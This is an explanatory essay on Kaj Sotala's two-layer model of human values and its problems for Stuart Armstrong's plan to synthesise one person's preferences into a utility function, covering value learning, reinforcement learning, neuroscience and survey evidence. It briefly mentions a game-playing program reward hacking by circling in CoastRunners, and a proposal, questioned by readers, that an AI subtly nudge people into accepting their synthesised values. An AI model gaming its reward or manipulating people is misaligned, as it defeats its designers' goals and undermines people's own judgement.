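# Kaj Sotala's two-layer model of human values and its problems for preference synthesis

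## Armstrong's plan for combining one person's preferences

On 24 January 2020, Kaj Sotala published "The two-layer model of human values, and problems with synthesizing preferences" on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where researchers discuss AI safety. Sotala argues that people's conscious preferences (the "character") are strategies that a deeper learning process in the brain (the "player") builds to gain reward. Seven months earlier, Stuart Armstrong had published a plan for combining one person's many preferences into a single mathematical object. If Sotala is right, Armstrong's plan works only with the strategies.

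### Why an AI might have to learn values

Anyone who wants a machine to pursue a goal has to state the goal in a form the machine can use. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, that form is a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. A utility function instead gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent with a utility function chooses the actions it expects to lead to the highest number.

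Writing such rules by hand can go wrong even in games. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a program found a bug that let it score highly by crashing around in circles, so it never finished the course. Human values are much harder to specify than the goal of a boat race. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Taylor and colleagues (2016), calls them "(at best) very difficult to pin down".

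The alternative is value learning, in which the AI works out what people value. Sotala had been thinking about this for some years, and argued in a 2016 paper that the standard concept of preference is not good enough to define what such an AI should learn. The paper's abstract appears in *New paper* (2016), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### Why behaviour is not enough

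Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's values, in the form of a reward function, from their actions. This requires an assumption about how rational the person is. For example, a chess player who loses may have wanted to win but played badly, or may have lost on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann formalized this ambiguity in a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, with all the person's biases and mistakes. Together, R and p produce a policy π = p(R), which specifies what the person does in every situation. Even an AI that knows π perfectly can't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that produces π. For example, a planner could ignore its input and always output π. Whatever the AI does on the person's behalf, its shortfall under some candidate reward function is at least half the worst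 possible shortfall.

Scientists usually resolve this kind of problem with Occam's razor, preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the pair (p, R), and by this measure the razor favours absurd explanations. One very short explanation is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed script. Another is that the person wants precisely each act they perform, when they perform it. A third is that the person is perfectly anti-rational and always chooses what they want least. Worse, reversing both the planner and the reward function in any sensible explanation gives another that predicts the same behaviour and is almost the same length, so an AI cannot use simplicity to determine whether people want something or its opposite.

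The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since one could always design a language in which the right answer is short. The claim that the sensible explanation is *longer* than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how much detail a true account of human bias would need, such as why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The mirror-image result, which is the more serious problem, doesn't depend on that conjecture.

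A normative assumption fills the gap. It is a choice about what counts as a person's preference, which no fact about behaviour can settle. Armstrong and Mindermann reason that people must already share many such assumptions, because they infer one another's wants all the time and often agree.

Their appendix suggests where to look for a good one. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him with a big win, and have judged from his manner that he holds the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same action. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head could tell which reward function she has by checking whether the procedure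 estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided its parts mean what they seem to mean.

Armstrong's later plan takes up that hint and defines preferences by mental states. This contrasts with a famous programme in economics that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, which was to define preferences by choices alone, without mental states.

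### From mental models to a weighted sum

Armstrong's research agenda, published on 17 June 2019, constructs a utility function, U_H, from the partial preferences of one human, H, at one moment. A partial preference is a preference inside a person's mental model that compares situations differing in one respect. Armstrong's examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor and not wanting to go down an alley for fear of a mugging. In a companion post, *Partial preferences and models*, Armstrong describes a world by the values of N variables and splits the description into two parts, y and z. Someone who compares being rich with being poor changes y and keeps z fixed. Armstrong later replaced this version with a looser one, in which a partial preference ranks some pairs of worlds and leaves others unranked. Each partial preference also has a weight for how strongly the person holds it,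 and only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

Armstrong acknowledges that treating these items as the person's preferences is a normative assumption, which the facts do not require anyone to make. The assumption avoids the 2017 theorem because the theorem concerns behaviour, while mental models are facts about what happens inside the brain. It also implies that two people who would act identically in every situation might still have different preferences, which some philosophers of mind would reject.

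The AI then has to find "I" and "rich" in a mass of neurons. This is the symbol grounding problem, the question of what makes an internal symbol stand for something in the outside world. Armstrong proposes that an internal variable stands for a feature of the world if knowing the variable's state lets an observer predict that feature. Armstrong thinks perfect precision is unnecessary because in ordinary life each concept comes with a "web of connotations", other concepts that vary along with it, and it makes little difference which of several closely correlated things the symbol "really" means. One danger is that an AI free to pick any internal variable, however contrived, could find one that correlates with almost anything.

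At any moment a person has only one or two of these models in mind, far too few to build from, so the AI must consider what the person *would* think if asked. But questions change people, and a long enough conversation can create new preferences. Armstrong therefore allows only "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that leave the person close to their ordinary state of mind. He would accept "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but not a lengthy scenario that could talk someone into a view. Questions about heaven, hell or conscious plants are allowed, but the answers get less weight because familiar concepts become hard to apply in such cases.

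Next, the AI groups similar partial preferences and generalises them, so that each group ranks all possible universes on its own narrow criterion. Fear of being mugged might become an aversion to violence and theft everywhere, with no effect on how universes rank in other respects. The AI then normalises the preferences, putting them on a common scale, either by a general rule or by using the person's own sense of how to trade one thing against another. Finally, it multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. Armstrong does not expect contradictions to cause much trouble, since preferences are rarely in total opposition and adding them up tends to produce a compromise. Armstrong suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

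Suppose someone's taste for cheesecake has weight 3, their wish to stay slim has weight 2, and they can eat cheesecake daily, weekly or never.

| Cheesecake | Taste score | Slimness score | Sum with taste weight 3 | Sum with taste weight 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Weekly | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With the original weights, weekly cheesecake scores 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.7 = 3.2 and wins, although it is not the best option for either taste or slimness. It would win for any taste weight between 1 and 3.5, so a rough measurement of that weight would be enough. The common scale matters more, because if slimness had run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, never eating cheesecake would have won easily, only because of the choice of units.

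The last column shows the effect of a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have, such as wanting to be more generous. If this person wishes they cared less about sweet things, and the wish is strong enough to cut the taste weight to 0.5, never eating cheesecake wins. In Armstrong's scheme, the AI first combines the meta-preferences by the same method of weighting and adding, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of lower-level preferences. Each meta-preference may refer only to levels below its own, which prevents circular references. A meta-preference does not always override a lower-level preference. For example, a vague wish to live up to some standard need not override a strong love for a particular person.

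Some meta-preferences concern the method of synthesis. A philosopher might want simple preferences to count for more, and the AI can adjust the procedure to reflect that. Armstrong also doubts that preferences should always be combined by simple addition. Preferences about one's own identity seem more fragile than preferences about the world, and in a sum, a large gain elsewhere can outweigh them completely. For these, Armstrong's earlier post *A theory of human values* proposes a "smooth minimum", which depends mostly on the least satisfied preference.

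### Why a utility function, and why a constructed one

Armstrong accepts that human preferences look nothing like a utility function, but he argues for ending with one because it would be more stable. An agent able to rewrite its own goals will come under pressure to remove inconsistencies, because they lead to losses. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, another of Armstrong's follow-ups, gives an example of a circular preference: the belief that Australia's cities get nicer as one goes clockwise along the coast. A person who acted on that belief would pay to move repeatedly and arrive back home poorer. In a September 2019 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gave this pressure as the reason to settle on a decent utility function early, rather than let values drift until they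 happen to stop somewhere. A utility function is also easier to transfer between agents or situations than other kinds of goal.

The stability argument gives a reason why one might want *some* utility function, but it doesn't determine which one. Armstrong insists that people construct U_H rather than discover it. A person's values are underdefined, in that many questions have no answer yet and could reasonably be answered in several ways. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong asks whether the way people behave when drunk reveals their true values, and responds by asking whether you want it to. Every choice of weights or scales likewise depends on what one wants. When a commenter on the agenda said that there are no "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against, Armstrong agreed, and gave that as a reason for speaking of synthesising U_H rather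 than learning it.

Armstrong aims for an adequate result rather than an ideal one. Many philosophers would have the person refine their views until they all fit together, a state they call reflective equilibrium. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that this state is too easy to reach by having very simple preferences, and that losing real values is a greater risk than keeping a messy list.

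### What Armstrong expected of it, and Wei Dai's objection

Armstrong estimated a more than 10% chance that this route could lead to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas would help other approaches. Armstrong thought the agenda had many gaps in implementation but no large conceptual ones, though Armstrong warned that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who hoped to make major progress on AI in a summer, could have said the same.

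Several of the limits are deliberate. U_H describes one person at one time, and Armstrong leaves open how to combine the U_H of different people. It is not a moral ideal, so a selfish person gets a selfish U_H. Armstrong is more troubled by other limits. Many people regard moral growth as part of who they are, and a fixed utility function leaves little room for it. People also tend to reject any values imposed on them. If an AI announced "this is what you really prefer", most would disagree, and Armstrong has no settled way to handle a preference against the whole procedure. One suggestion is to involve the person in building U_H. Another, which readers questioned, is to have the AI subtly nudge the person towards accepting it.

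Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and a long-standing contributor to AI safety, objected to Armstrong's claim that standard machine learning should be able to generalise partial preferences to all possible universes. Dai values the existence of positive conscious experiences. Extending that preference to every universe would require judging whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having such an experience, and Dai has no idea how to do that. People deal with such questions by doing philosophy, so an AI might have to learn to do philosophy too. Dai has pointed others to the essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* for the reasons behind this pessimism. The essay contrasts humans, who can at least notice that they are confused, with learning systems that extrapolate more or less at random when a case is unlike their training.

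Armstrong conceded that machine learning was not up to the task yet, but disagreed with Dai about where the problem lay. He thought the AI should work out what "positive conscious experience" means as part of symbol grounding, before generalising anything.

That moves the difficulty without removing it, because Armstrong's method of grounding relies on concepts that vary together in normal human experience, and Dai's example matters in cases where they don't. Armstrong's fallback is to give less weight to preferences about strange cases and to steer away from futures where moral categories break down. But for someone who cares whether insects or learning algorithms can suffer, this discounts the preference in just the cases it is about.

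Dai and Armstrong had argued over a version of this before, under *A theory of human values*. Dai asked what the AI should do for a person who wants to work out their values by philosophy, such as the philosopher William MacAskill, and suggested that the AI would have to learn philosophy from him. Armstrong replied that the AI could simulate MacAskill until the simulation found a good method, but would more likely produce something that MacAskill could see the point of and still find a bit ad hoc. Armstrong considers that adequate. Dai worried that it would lock in people's values before anyone knew how to reason about them properly. Whether that knowledge has to come first was still an open question in a later interview, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*.

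## How the two-layer model says values are formed

Armstrong's plan combines a person's existing preferences. Sotala's post is about how those preferences form. It joins two older ideas, one about the mind from the blogger Sarah Constantin and one about the brain from the LessWrong writer Jacob Cannell.

### The player and the learning machine

Constantin, who credits the idea to her husband Andrew Rettek, compares the mind to games like Dungeons & Dragons, where a player first designs a character with certain strengths and weaknesses and then has to play within them. The player is the whole mind, which chooses strategies subconsciously, and the character is how it feels from the inside to carry them out. When the player has classed a task as unimportant, the person experiences this as forgetting to do it, and when an alliance with someone would be useful, the person experiences this as liking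 them. People who say they cared but forgot are sincere, because they speak as the character, which can't observe the player directly.

In 2015, Cannell hypothesized that very little of the mind is innate beyond the machinery for learning and reward, a rough architecture, and a small library of simple circuits. On this view, the brain learns the rest from experience, which makes it a "universal learning machine". For example, infants have basic taste detectors and a crude sense of which tastes are good. Feedback from digestion and general health refines this sense over the years, until some adults enjoy coffee and beer.

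In Sotala's model, the player is the learning machinery, which searches for a brain configuration that works well. The character is the set of emotions, tastes and identities the search has found so far. Even a firm identity, such as being "a technical person", can change when new strategies become viable.

The two sources fit together less well than they seem to, because they give the lower layer different aims. Constantin's player directs behaviour towards reproductive fitness, while Cannell's machine pursues whatever its reward system rewards. In Constantin's example, her baby wants to nurse at night, which prevents her from having another child. That would have been in his interest when food was scarce, but to him it probably feels like missing his mother. If the player aims at fitness, something in the baby's mind is working to prevent a sibling, whereas if it aims at reward, he needs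 no representation of siblings. He seeks milk and closeness because they are rewarding, and natural selection shaped those rewards so that seeking them would help delay a sibling.

The reward version is easier to defend, since no organism can observe its own lifetime fitness. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, had already used work by Singh and colleagues to explain how the two aims connect. Evolution selects among reward functions, favouring those that lead to behaviour that happens to raise fitness. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, agents could not raise their fitness in the first half of their lives. The best reward function still rewarded them for practising simple skills during that time, because the actions that raised fitness in adulthood built on those skills. Such agents find play rewarding because it helps them raise their fitness later, but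 they do not play for that purpose.

Wei Dai proposed a similar division of the mind about ten years before Sotala's post. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, an unconscious part wants health, sex, status and power. It cannot act directly, so it steers a conscious part through pleasure and pain, and by changing what that part wants. The conscious part may love number theory for its own sake, unaware that the interest serves to win status, and may later find mathematics pointless and turn to politics. One reader objected that an unconscious part with that much control would switch pain off whenever it didn't serve its goals, so torture wouldn't hurt. The objection also counts against Constantin's more calculating player. It would not apply to a fixed reward system that is good on average but sometimes useless or harmful.

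### Learning to want something

Reward and value are different things in this theory. Reward arrives at a particular moment. The value of a situation is all the reward that a learner can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. *Reward Bases*, a 2024 paper on how animals learn about several kinds of reward, uses the standard formula:

V(s) = E[r + γr′ + γ²r″ + …]

Here s is the situation, E means the expected amount, r is the reward now, and r′ and r″ are the rewards one and two steps later. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. The learner doesn't know V(s) and has to estimate it, correcting the estimate whenever things turn out better or worse than expected. The size of the surprise is the prediction error:

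δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the situation that comes next. The learner then adds a fraction of δ, called the learning rate, to its estimate of V(s).

Suppose a child finishes a piece of music in front of her teacher, and the teacher praises her. The praise is worth r = 1 and ends the episode, so V(s′) is 0. The learning rate is 0.1, and the situation just before the praise has an initial value of 0. The first time, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value rises to 0.1. The second time, the praise is slightly less surprising, so δ is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19. After ten rounds, the value is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. By now the child wants to be in that situation for its own sake, and the stored value contains no information about the praise that produced it.

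Value also spreads back to earlier events. If the child joins an orchestra and this leads to another such performance, then with γ = 0.9 the prediction error on joining is 0 + 0.9 × 0.65 − 0, or about 0.59. The value of joining rises to about 0.06 before anyone in the orchestra has praised her. Sotala's 2016 paper describes the same pattern in phobias. Someone afraid of snakes turns down a trip to the zoo, then grows anxious about any occasion where a friend might suggest the zoo, and so on.

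That paper defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. They are concepts that group situations in which a person has received reward, and the person feels their value as a positive or negative emotional tone. As evidence, Sotala cites DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing program, which came to represent *Space Invaders* positions as similar when they had similar value, even if they looked different on screen. Sotala also cites the finding that rats normally dislike very salty tastes but start to want and like them when short of salt, which is how a value function should respond to the body's needs.

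On its own, though, the equation explains only values that fade when the original reward stops. If the teacher stops praising the child, δ turns negative and the value falls to about 0.23 after ten performances without praise. Sotala calls values that fade this way instrumental and distinguishes them from intrinsic values, which survive. Explaining why an adult has played for decades without an audience requires adding something to the equation, perhaps another source of reward that replaced the praise.

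### How a bad experience produces a subagent

Learning in small steps works poorly for disasters, because a learner that needs many bad experiences to become wary is unlikely to survive them. Sotala's earlier post *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, which he draws on for the two-layer model, describes an imaginary robot that handles disasters better. When its pain sensors register serious damage, the robot stores a memory of the situation and what led up to it. It uses the memory to train a fear model, which sounds an alarm in similar situations. It then creates a "manager" subprogram that learns which actions would set off the alarm and blocks them in advance. If the alarm does go off, a "firefighter" subprogram takes over and tries to make it stop.

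These subagents compete for a shared workspace that corresponds to consciousness. Each submits thoughts or intentions, and those with more votes are more likely to enter. An intention that stays there long enough becomes an action. A separate narrator sees only what passes through the workspace and explains it as the behaviour of a single robot. So if a manager keeps the robot away from a task by voting for any available distraction, the narrator concludes that the robot is forgetful. This is a possible mechanism for Constantin's forgotten task.

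The design resembles Internal Family Systems (IFS), Richard Schwartz's form of psychotherapy, which treats the mind as a collection of parts. IFS calls the parts that hold painful memories "exiles". For example, someone may have an exile that carries the pain of past romantic rejections, a manager that stops them from asking anyone out, and a firefighter that makes them drink after the next rejection. Managers and firefighters are both protectors, and both respond to the alarm, which is only a rough sign of danger. Since just thinking about a subject can be enough to cause fear, a manager may stop a person from even thinking about it.

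A subagent can also use reasoning to defend its aim. Sotala connects this with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, in which moral judgements are mostly quick intuitions and the reasons come afterwards. Haidt used a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with two forms of contraception. Most people say at once that it was wrong. Some cite the risk of birth defects, and when someone reminds them of the contraception, they look for another reason. In Sotala's account, the learning machinery has set the goal of preventing some outcome and uses reasoning to achieve it, so rebutting the argument leaves the conviction in place.

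The post's other cases come from therapy. Qiaochu Yuan describes people who start out upset that a coworker criticised them and, as the therapeutic work goes on, end up crying because their father never said he was proud of them. After seeing this, Yuan finds it hard to take people's reactions at face value. Sotala also cites *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, by the psychotherapists Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley. According to Sotala's *Book summary*, the book treats effective therapy as a way of updating beliefs. In one of its cases, people cannot act confidently because part of them predicts that confidence will have terrible consequences. When that prediction changes, the block disappears.

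If therapy can do this, the character can still change after the game begins. Constantin has the player create a personality "fairly early in life", though she allows that its strategies can change later, as when exposure therapy ends a fear. Sotala went further in the comments on his post, saying he should have mentioned that the analogy is wrong here because the player keeps changing the character. He compared this to games that let players reassign the points they have spent on a character. New parents often find that their values have shifted, and a student may try a few subjects and switch to one that proves surprisingly absorbing. In Sotala's terms, the player has written a new preference into the character.

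### The neuroscience

Cannell's evidence includes experiments on ferrets. Sharma and colleagues rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally serves hearing. In the adult animals, the auditory cortex had patches of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does. Rewired ferrets could also use their auditory cortex to detect light, and lost this ability when experimenters destroyed that area.

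The neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but deny that the auditory cortex took on a new function. The ferrets only had to notice a light, which doesn't require cells tuned to angles. A generic ability to detect signals from any sense would be enough. Makin and Krakauer conclude that a piece of cortex can't switch to an unrelated job at any age. Like them, Cannell thinks that the cortex consists mostly of similar, general-purpose modules, but they put much tighter limits on how experience can shape those modules.

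Echolocation points to a similar compromise. Some blind people learn to navigate by echoes, and Cannell cites scans in which they process the echoes largely with "visual" cortex. The 2019 study *Retinotopic-like maps of spatial sound in primary ‘visual’ cortex* found that in blind echolocators, this area maps the positions of sounds much as it maps visual space in sighted people. Blind people who didn't echolocate had no such map, so blindness alone doesn't produce it. But the researchers think the map relies on a spatial layout that develops there even without visual input.

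Readers of Cannell's article raised the rival theory that the brain is a set of specialised modules shaped by evolution. One pointed out that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, even across species, and that damage to some of them causes specific disabilities such as face blindness. Many mammals can also perform complex behaviour straight after birth. On this view, general learning may be only an inefficient fallback for when the specialised modules fail. Cannell replied that a region's job may depend on its location, since the visual area is the one closest to the visual input. He said face blindness fits either theory, because damage to the brain's hardware also destroys the software loaded onto it. Stroke patients also often recover, which Cannell attributed to other regions relearning what was lost.

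The first two replies hold up reasonably well, but recovery from stroke no longer looks like good evidence for Cannell. Makin and Krakauer describe a study in which researchers destroyed the patch of a mouse's cortex that served one whisker. Neighbouring cells that already responded to that whisker came to respond more strongly, but only after the researchers plucked the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on it. No new cells began responding to it.

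All of this evidence, including the ferrets that see with their auditory cortex, concerns perception and doesn't show how desires form. Sotala's model could survive if much of perception were innate, as long as experience shapes what people want. It would be harder to defend if evolution had also given people many specific desires and aversions, because the player would then have built less of the character. Sotala's 2016 paper contains a possible example, suggesting that people may feel disgust at sibling incest because of the Westermarck effect, a proposed mechanism that makes people averse to sex with their own siblings.

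The evidence for learning from reward is much more direct. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) explains that bursts of activity in dopamine neurons of the midbrain reflect the prediction error δ and act as a teaching signal. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) reports general agreement that prediction errors drive learning, but much controversy about how the brain computes them. Reward may not be the only thing that drives learning. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) describe a dopamine signal that teaches without carrying value. A habit formed that way would be part of the character but would not be a strategy for getting reward.

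It is less clear where the rewards themselves come from. The music example assumed that praise was worth 1. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) points out that the environment doesn't label anything as good, not even food. Evolution presumably built internal mechanisms to do so. One proposal, Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), defines reward as whatever moves the body back towards its internal balance, so water is rewarding to the thirsty. This works well for thirst, but it is harder to say what balance praise restores, and much of what Sotala wants to explain, such as political opinions and the wish to be admired, depends on social rewards. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where Does Value Come From?*, list the origin of reward functions among the open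 challenges for this whole approach to animal behaviour.

### The clinical evidence

The support for subagents is weaker. Sotala notes "conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence" for IFS beyond a few pilot studies, and presents his post as an argument that something like it could be true. He relies partly on his own experience and that of people he knows. Yuan's observation is suggestive, but someone who looks for childhood pain in a conversation will often find some, whether or not it caused the anger at the coworker.

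Sotala's robot example doesn't fill this gap, because he gave the robot managers by design. He says that ordinary reinforcement learning should, given enough time, learn to avoid frightening situations without them. The example shows that dedicated protectors would be useful and would fail in ways that look familiar, but not that a reward learner would develop them on its own. If people do have such parts, either the learning process discovered the arrangement or evolution supplied a system for creating them. If evolution did, that system would have to be added to Cannell's short list of what is innate.

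Haidt's work at least rests on psychological research, though it covers only moral judgement. Even there, Sotala concedes in his 2016 paper that his framework would not have predicted the tendency of less emotional people to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, that is, answers that favour the best overall outcome.

### Do the layers match parts of the brain?

In the comments on Sotala's post, Steven Byrnes, who later wrote *Inner alignment in the brain*, suggested an anatomical version of the two layers. The character is the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. The player is everything beneath it. When a spider scuttles past, an old visual system in the midbrain matches the dark, moving shape to an inborn template and raises an alarm. The neocortex registers both the alarm and the spider, and learns that spiders are scary.

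Byrnes also doubted Sotala's suggestion that learning may partly rewrite the reward mechanisms. He expects the circuits that compute emotions to stay the same while their inputs change. These circuits receive information about debts or promotions only through the cortex. If the cortex predicts fear, they produce fear, which reinforces the prediction by appearing to confirm it. A person can stay in such a loop for decades, and from the outside the emotion circuits would seem to have changed.

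Another commenter argued that Byrnes had put the boundary between player and character in the wrong place. People learn their unconscious coping strategies, so those strategies must be in the cortex, yet Constantin's scheme assigns them to the player. The commenter compared the brain to an artificial neural network, with the character as the trained network and the player as the procedure that adjusts its connections. On this view, the cortex contains both, and the parts of the brain beneath it supply the reward signal, so they are part of the game the player is playing.

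The comparison fits Sotala's definition better. If the player is the process that learns from reward, it can't also be the source of that reward, and Byrnes's division separates the two. He makes this explicit in a later update to *Inner alignment in the brain*, which groups most of the rest of the brain with the neocortex as the part that learns from scratch and leaves the hypothalamus and brainstem on the other side. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the two parts as a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

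The same commenter also disliked the player and character model, and preferred to think of many agents side by side. In this view, a coping strategy is a prediction, such as "cheesecake will make me safe", and people can often find it by asking themselves what they expect to happen. In Constantin's model, by contrast, the character cannot see the player, which is known only by inference. The therapies that Sotala cites rely on people being able to find and revise these predictions, so his own evidence favours the commenter on this point.

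## Why the model makes trouble for combining preferences

Sotala's complaint about Armstrong's agenda is that everything in it happens at the level of the character. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. A person's conscious preferences are strategies, which the player adopted because it predicted that they would lead to reward.
2. Armstrong's agenda collects conscious preferences, weights them and adds them up.
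3. So the resulting utility function may fix in place strategies whose purpose it has missed.

The first premise is probably too strong if it covers every conscious preference, since some habits and aversions may not come from reward learning. But the argument only requires it to hold for many conscious preferences. The argument also requires a premise Sotala leaves mostly implicit, that a strategy isn't worth keeping once it fails to serve its purpose. Someone who has come to love the strategy for its own sake could deny that.

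Fixing preferences in place also causes a problem. In ordinary life the player keeps revising the character, so a strategy that stops working tends to disappear. Armstrong wants a utility function precisely because it doesn't change over time, so if U_H contains a failed strategy, that strategy will stay in it.

### The survey on press freedom

Sotala's first example is a survey that Armstrong had used to show how unsettled people's values are. Interviewers asked Americans around 1950 whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, and whether American journalists should be free to report from the USSR. These are the shares who agreed, as Armstrong gives them:

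| Order of questions | Communist journalists in the US | American journalists in the USSR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communist journalists first | 36% | 66% |
| American journalists first | 73% | 90% |

Armstrong doesn't name the study. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, trace the result to a 1948 experiment that Hyman and Sheatsley published in 1950. The 2018 paper gives the lowest figure as 37%. The two rows describe different groups of people, so the survey doesn't show any one person giving both answers.

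Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller effect. The case counts in Smith's *Conditional Order Effects* (1982) imply that about 57% of respondents would admit Russian reporters when asked about them first, and about 76% when asked about American reporters first. The gap was 19 points, down from 36 or 37. Smith also found that the order changed support for American reporters only among people who refused to admit Russian ones. In that group, 40% supported access for Americans when asked about them first, but only 22% did after refusing the Russians.

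The usual explanation is a norm of fairness. People who think only about communist journalists answer from their dislike of communism, but those who have just demanded access for their own side's reporters notice that fairness requires the same for the other side. Stark and colleagues reason that this can happen only if respondents accept the norm, favour one side over the other, and don't think of fairness until the second question. Between 2013 and 2015 they ran a similar experiment with different questions, asking whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to spend money on elections. Order affected the answers in six of the seven samples where people favoured one side, and in none of the four where they didn't. In the United States the shifts were only five or six points.

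Armstrong and Sotala agree that question order changed the survey answers, but disagree about what those answers expressed. In Armstrong's reading, most respondents held both a soft belief in press freedom and a soft nationalism, and the first question made one of these more prominent. He concludes that their values on this subject were underdetermined, so there is no fact about which answer was the real one. Sotala accepts that people's deeper values are underdetermined, but doesn't think the survey shows it. He treats political opinions as strategies for obtaining deeper rewards. In his view, changing the order led people to consider different information when choosing a strategy, but didn't change the rewards they wanted.

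The fairness explanation is consistent with both Sotala's reading and Armstrong's. Reminding everyone about fairness before either question wouldn't show which reading is right either. Sotala would expect the order effect to disappear because everyone had the same information, and Armstrong could expect the same because everyone had received the same nudge.

A better test would vary what people can gain from holding an opinion. If opposing communist journalists is a way to keep the neighbours' respect, respondents' answers should shift when they learn that the neighbours will hear them, and shift the other way if the neighbours are known to be liberals. If people hold the value only weakly, almost any prompt should shift their answers, especially if they have thought little about the subject.

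There is a little evidence on that last point. In another experiment that Smith analysed, questions about feeling powerless and ignored lowered people's confidence in big companies. The drop was largest among people in the middle of the scale, from 33% to 10%. Smith suspected that many people in this group had weak attitudes, but found little to confirm it. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 Germans whether they supported government aid to others in Germany and in the EU, and found no significant effect of order. They suggest that people hold firm views on the subject, but they didn't measure firmness. Their study could also have missed a small effect. The share who agreed strongly moved by about four points on each question, in the direction we would expect if people were trying to be fair. These shifts are close in size to those in the American experiment on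 election spending.

Even a clear result from the neighbours test would show only that opinions serve a purpose, which is half of Sotala's reading. To show that the deeper rewards stay stable, someone would have to measure them separately from the opinions.

The survey does less damage to Armstrong's plan than it might seem, because his one-step hypotheticals all start from the person's ordinary state of mind, so in effect every question comes first. For many people in 1948, the AI would have recorded a wish to send reporters to Moscow, a wish to keep communist reporters out, and, if it asked, a wish to be fair. It would then have to use the weighted sum to settle the matter. Sotala asks whether any of those three wishes is the kind of thing that should go into the sum.

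### Generosity and consistency

Sotala argues that meta-preferences, the preferences people have about their own wants, also belong to the character, so they may not solve the problem. Armstrong's two stock examples are "I want to be more generous" and "I want to have consistent preferences". According to Sotala, the first may exist because the learning system has found that people admire generosity. The second may exist because consistency is a useful rule of thumb and because it supports an identity as a logical thinker, which earns approval.

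This matters in Armstrong's scheme because meta-preferences change the weights of everything below them. If someone values consistency mainly because it makes them look clever, their U_H might give less weight to real attachments that don't fit together neatly, and they could lose things they love for the sake of an image.

Generosity is a weaker example for Sotala. Suppose a woman learns that she first became generous because it made people like her. She may not mind, because she is glad to be generous, the people she helps are better off, and she has gotten everything she expected. An unflattering origin doesn't by itself give her a reason to stop. To support the objection, Sotala needs a case where the strategy fails by the person's own standards.

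### The cheesecake case

Sotala gave an example in the comments, which he called silly. Someone consciously wants as much cheesecake as possible to exist. They want this because they feel generally unsafe, and part of their mind has learned to associate cheesecake with safety and predicts that enough of it will finally make them feel all right. They are unaware of this prediction and have built elaborate theories about why cheesecake is the best use of atoms. An AI correctly extracts the conscious preference and fills the world with cheesecake, but the person feels no safer and their theories begin to seem less convincing.

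Armstrong's agenda addresses cases that look much like this one. Suppose a man wants to date a particular woman because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. Under the agenda, the AI would record "being happy" and "being respected" as his preferences, and steer him away from her if he is wrong about what dating her would bring. Armstrong also notes that people often expect lasting satisfaction from reaching a goal when they wouldn't feel it, and he counts this as a factual error in the preference.

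The same correction would change the result in the earlier cheesecake example, where a taste for cheesecake with weight 3 made eating it weekly the best option. Suppose that 2.5 of those 3 units came from the expectation of safety. The AI would move them to a separate preference for being safe, which cheesecake does nothing to satisfy. The taste for cheesecake would then have a weight of 0.5, and never eating it would become the best option.

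So Sotala's claim that *everything* in the agenda is on the character level is too strong. Armstrong even allows for unconscious partial preferences. His examples are what philosophers call aliefs, gut-level attitudes that can persist despite a person's beliefs, such as a fear of flying in someone who knows that planes are safe.

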